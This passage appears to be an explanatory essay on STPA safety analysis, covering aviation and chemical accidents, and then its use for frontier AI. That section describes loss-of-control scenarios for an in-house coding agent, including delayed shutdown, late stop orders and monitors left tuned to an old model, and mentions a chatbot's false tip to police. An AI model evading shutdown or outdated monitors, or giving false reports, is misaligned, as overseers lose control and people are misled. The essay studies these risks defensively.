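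The designers had installed backup sensors and computers in case of failures, and had tested what would happen if one stopped working. At Warsaw the sensors were working, so a backup would have measured the same light load. Airbus later lowered the weight threshold to 2 tons. Thomas advocates Leveson's approach, and his account concentrates on the software. The official Polish investigation put more of the blame on the crew's decisions in the bad weather, but it also found that the aircraft's design had limited their ability to brake.

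### The four steps of STPA

In Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), an accident is a loss of control over a system, whether or not any part of the system failed.

Analysts begin by naming losses, the outcomes they find unacceptable, such as deaths or damage to the aircraft. They also name hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. At Warsaw, the hazard was that the aircraft didn't slow down enough after landing. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing something like "brake failure" as a hazard, because analysts who start from one component can easily overlook other causes.

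Second, they draw the control structure, a diagram showing who or what commands each part of the system and what information comes back. Leveson does this for Warsaw in *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*. The pilot commands the software, the software commands the reversers, and sensors report the state of the aircraft. Each controller acts on its own representation of that state, called its process model. After touchdown, the pilot's process model was correct, but the software's still represented the aircraft as in flight, so the software did not carry out the pilot's command.

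The third step is to consider four ways each command could be unsafe. For the command to deploy the reversers, the list might look like this.

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The aircraft is on the runway and the reversers stay shut |
| Someone or something gives it when it is dangerous | The reversers deploy in flight |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The reversers deploy nine seconds after touchdown |
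| It stops too soon or continues too long | The reversers close while the aircraft is still moving fast |

The A320's designers built the block to prevent the second problem, but at Warsaw it caused the third. An analyst who fills in all four rows has to consider both problems.

Finally, the analysts write scenarios that explain how each unsafe command could come about. The reversers might stay shut because a sensor broke or because the command never reached them. They might also stay shut with every sensor working, because the aircraft landed in a way that didn't meet the software's conditions. That scenario would give the designers a reason to change the conditions or let the pilot override the block.

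This scenario is easy to write now that the accident has happened. STPA prompts engineers to consider how working sensors could be misleading, but the engineers have to know that wheels can slide on a wet runway. A fair test of the method needs analysts who haven't heard about the accident.

### Comparisons with older methods

Leveson considers Jamal and colleagues' 2022 study of a fertilizer plant the best comparison of STPA with HAZOP. Members of a qualified HAZOP team had analyzed the plant's carbon dioxide removal system before it went into service and recommended 436 actions. But they missed the need to close a gas supply valve when another unit shut down automatically, and this omission contributed to a hydrogen fire.

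A team of STPA specialists then analyzed the same system, using only information from before the plant started up. They didn't know about the fire, but they identified its causes and the changes needed to prevent it. The team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, took less than half the time, and knew the system less well.

This is impressive, but the comparison was uneven. The researchers chose a plant with an incident that HAZOP had already missed, so HAZOP could at best have tied on that incident. A fairer study would pick plants without regard to which method had failed there. Leveson also doesn't report how many recommendations the STPA team made in total, or how many false alarms either team raised. John Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, appears to have co-written the study.

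Thomas also co-wrote *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024), which reports the largest test of STPA by regulators. About 20 experts from the FAA, NASA and other aviation bodies learned STPA and applied it to real aircraft systems. They learned only afterwards what had gone wrong with those systems in service. They had found real flaws that teams using standard methods had overlooked. However, the report's findings come from surveys of the participants, which are weaker evidence than a count of flaws found and missed. Most participants also believed that STPA would have caught the problems with the 737 MAX more reliably than current methods, but they already knew what those problems were.

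The advocates' broader claims are hard to accept at face value. Leveson and Thomas say that in every evaluation, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more. In her slides, Leveson refers to hundreds of evaluations, all favoring STPA. Yet her 2026 paper says that very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP exist, and that many published ones used inexperienced STPA teams or very simple systems. The perfect record may partly reflect who conducts the evaluations and which results they publish.

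STPA can also go badly. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, a 2026 presentation, describes an audit of a government-funded project whose talented, experienced engineers had spent several years applying the method to an important information system without getting the expected results. Thomas and Van Houdt say a team normally needs an expert facilitator, typically someone with years of experience leading STPA projects.

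The evidence justifies trying STPA on a new technology, but it doesn't show how many accidents STPA would prevent. Engineers have already tried it on electric aircraft that take off vertically, as in *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025). The regulators' experts considered this a promising use because such aircraft have too little history to provide reliable failure rates.

### What carries over between accidents

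Past accidents can still help someone who uses STPA, but how much depends on how the accidents are described. Leveson distinguishes three levels of causes. The lowest level is the events themselves, which are usually unique to one accident. The middle level is the conditions that allowed those events, such as a bad valve design, which can recur in similar systems. The highest level is the organizational reasons for those conditions, which can recur throughout an industry.

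Two later crashes had the same middle-level cause as Warsaw. In 2008 a Learjet's tires burst during takeoff in South Carolina and damaged the sensors that showed the plane was on the ground. When the pilots tried to stop, the computer blocked the reversers and increased forward thrust, and four people died. In 2012 a Tupolev landed so gently in a crosswind at Moscow that its weight switches didn't register the landing. Expecting the reversers to deploy, the pilots quickly applied high engine power, which sped the aircraft up until it hit a highway embankment.

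An engineer who classified the Warsaw crash as "software treats an aircraft on the ground as airborne" would have found it relevant to both later crashes. If the engineer had classified it as "crosswind on a wet runway", it would not have seemed relevant to burst tires.

The highest level can connect accidents that have even less in common. The table applies Leveson's three levels to two chemical disasters. The details of the Bhopal leak come from her *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), and those of the explosion at a Shell plant in Moerdijk come from her 2026 paper.

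| Level | Bhopal, India, 1984 | Moerdijk, Netherlands, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Events | Workers washed out pipes without inserting a safety disk, and toxic gas escaped | Catalyst pellets reacted with a chemical during a restart, and a reactor exploded |
| Conditions | Refrigeration was off and maintenance was overdue | The reactor had too few temperature sensors, and a safety system shut the gas outlet |
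| Organizational causes | Managers cut costs, despite a similar leak the year before | Nobody retested the catalyst after its composition changed, despite similar incidents at other Shell plants |

Before the explosion at Moerdijk, everyone believed that the catalyst and the chemical could not react, because tests had once shown they were safe together. The catalyst had changed since those tests. Leveson suggests that engineers write down the assumptions behind a design and watch for changes that could make them false, which they could do without having seen an explosion.

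She is probably right that organizational causes recur, but this doesn't make them good predictors. As with the memo after Davis-Besse, it is hard to say how often the same signs appear at companies that never have a disaster.

### Hazard analysis for frontier AI

Identifying organizational causes is especially useful to AI companies, which have few accidents of their own to study. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied the method to an AI agent working inside an AI company and found technical causes as well as organizational ones, such as commercial pressure to delay a shutdown. The paper also cites a pilot study at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in the company's services. Google estimated that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

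In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analyzed a typical developer whose AI agent writes code for the company's own systems. They wanted to know how people could lose the ability to check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time. No catastrophe of this kind has happened, so they couldn't calculate a rate from past cases. They also decided against HAZOP, which they thought was better suited to processes with a clear intended design than to systems that might work against their operators.

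The STPA analysis has six losses and eight hazards. In one of its scenarios, safety staff order the agent to stop, but only after it has produced something harmful. This can happen even if nothing breaks, because the warning may sit in a queue, or the staff may see the danger at once and then lose time to the company's approval process. Late information was also the problem with Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police.

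Using a related method, Carlucci and colleagues described how safeguards could weaken during ordinary work. For example, a company might upgrade its model but keep monitors tuned to the old one. It could notice the mismatch and retest the monitors without any record of accidents.

These scenarios are plausible, but the researchers worked from public documents and couldn't check whether any of them occur in practice. They say other analysts might have identified different hazards. They also used a language model to suggest scenarios, and warn that this can skew which ones people consider. They didn't rank the hazards by likelihood or severity, so a company would have to decide which to address first.

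### Losses that nobody lists

A more basic limit of STPA is that people have to name the losses before the analysis begins. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing everyone with a stake in the system, asking what they value, and turning each value into a loss. Analysts then link every hazard to at least one loss on the list. If a kind of harm isn't on the list, analysts have no reason to look for its causes.

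Both AI analyses have this limit. Mylius took his hazards from an existing threat model. The six losses that Carlucci and colleagues chose include the company's trade secrets, reputation, revenue and control of its own systems, but not anyone's death. They deliberately took the developer's point of view and left losses to society for a wider analysis.

Engineers have had to extend their idea of a loss before. In 2004 Leveson pointed out that the most common accident models assumed an uncontrolled release of energy, as in an explosion or a crash. As people came to depend on computers, lost or incorrect information could also do serious damage. An engineer who looked only for releases of energy could have analyzed a bank's computer system thoroughly without considering that damage.

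A broad list of losses helps analysts find new hazards. If the toy inspector starts with "injury to a child" and asks how the magnetic construction set could cause one, she could work out the danger herself, provided she knows that children swallow small objects and that magnets attract each other. STPA is well suited to cases like this, where a factor new to the case base causes a familiar kind of loss, because it directs attention to causes that nobody has recorded.

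Harms from the study that published people's DNA are harder to identify. An ethics board that lists only losses to participants will miss harms to their relatives, but it might think of them if it asks who else has a stake in the study. Even that question may not be enough to identify the harm from the companion chatbot that makes its users impatient with their friends. The users and the company would probably think of fraud, addiction and suicide, but somebody would have to recognize patience with one's friends as something a person can lose.

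The analysts could add a loss general enough to cover everything, such as "people's lives get worse", but they would then struggle to name a hazard. Leveson and Thomas advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard because it doesn't specify the condition to prevent. For the chatbot, the analysts would have to say how people's lives could get worse, which is what they haven't noticed.
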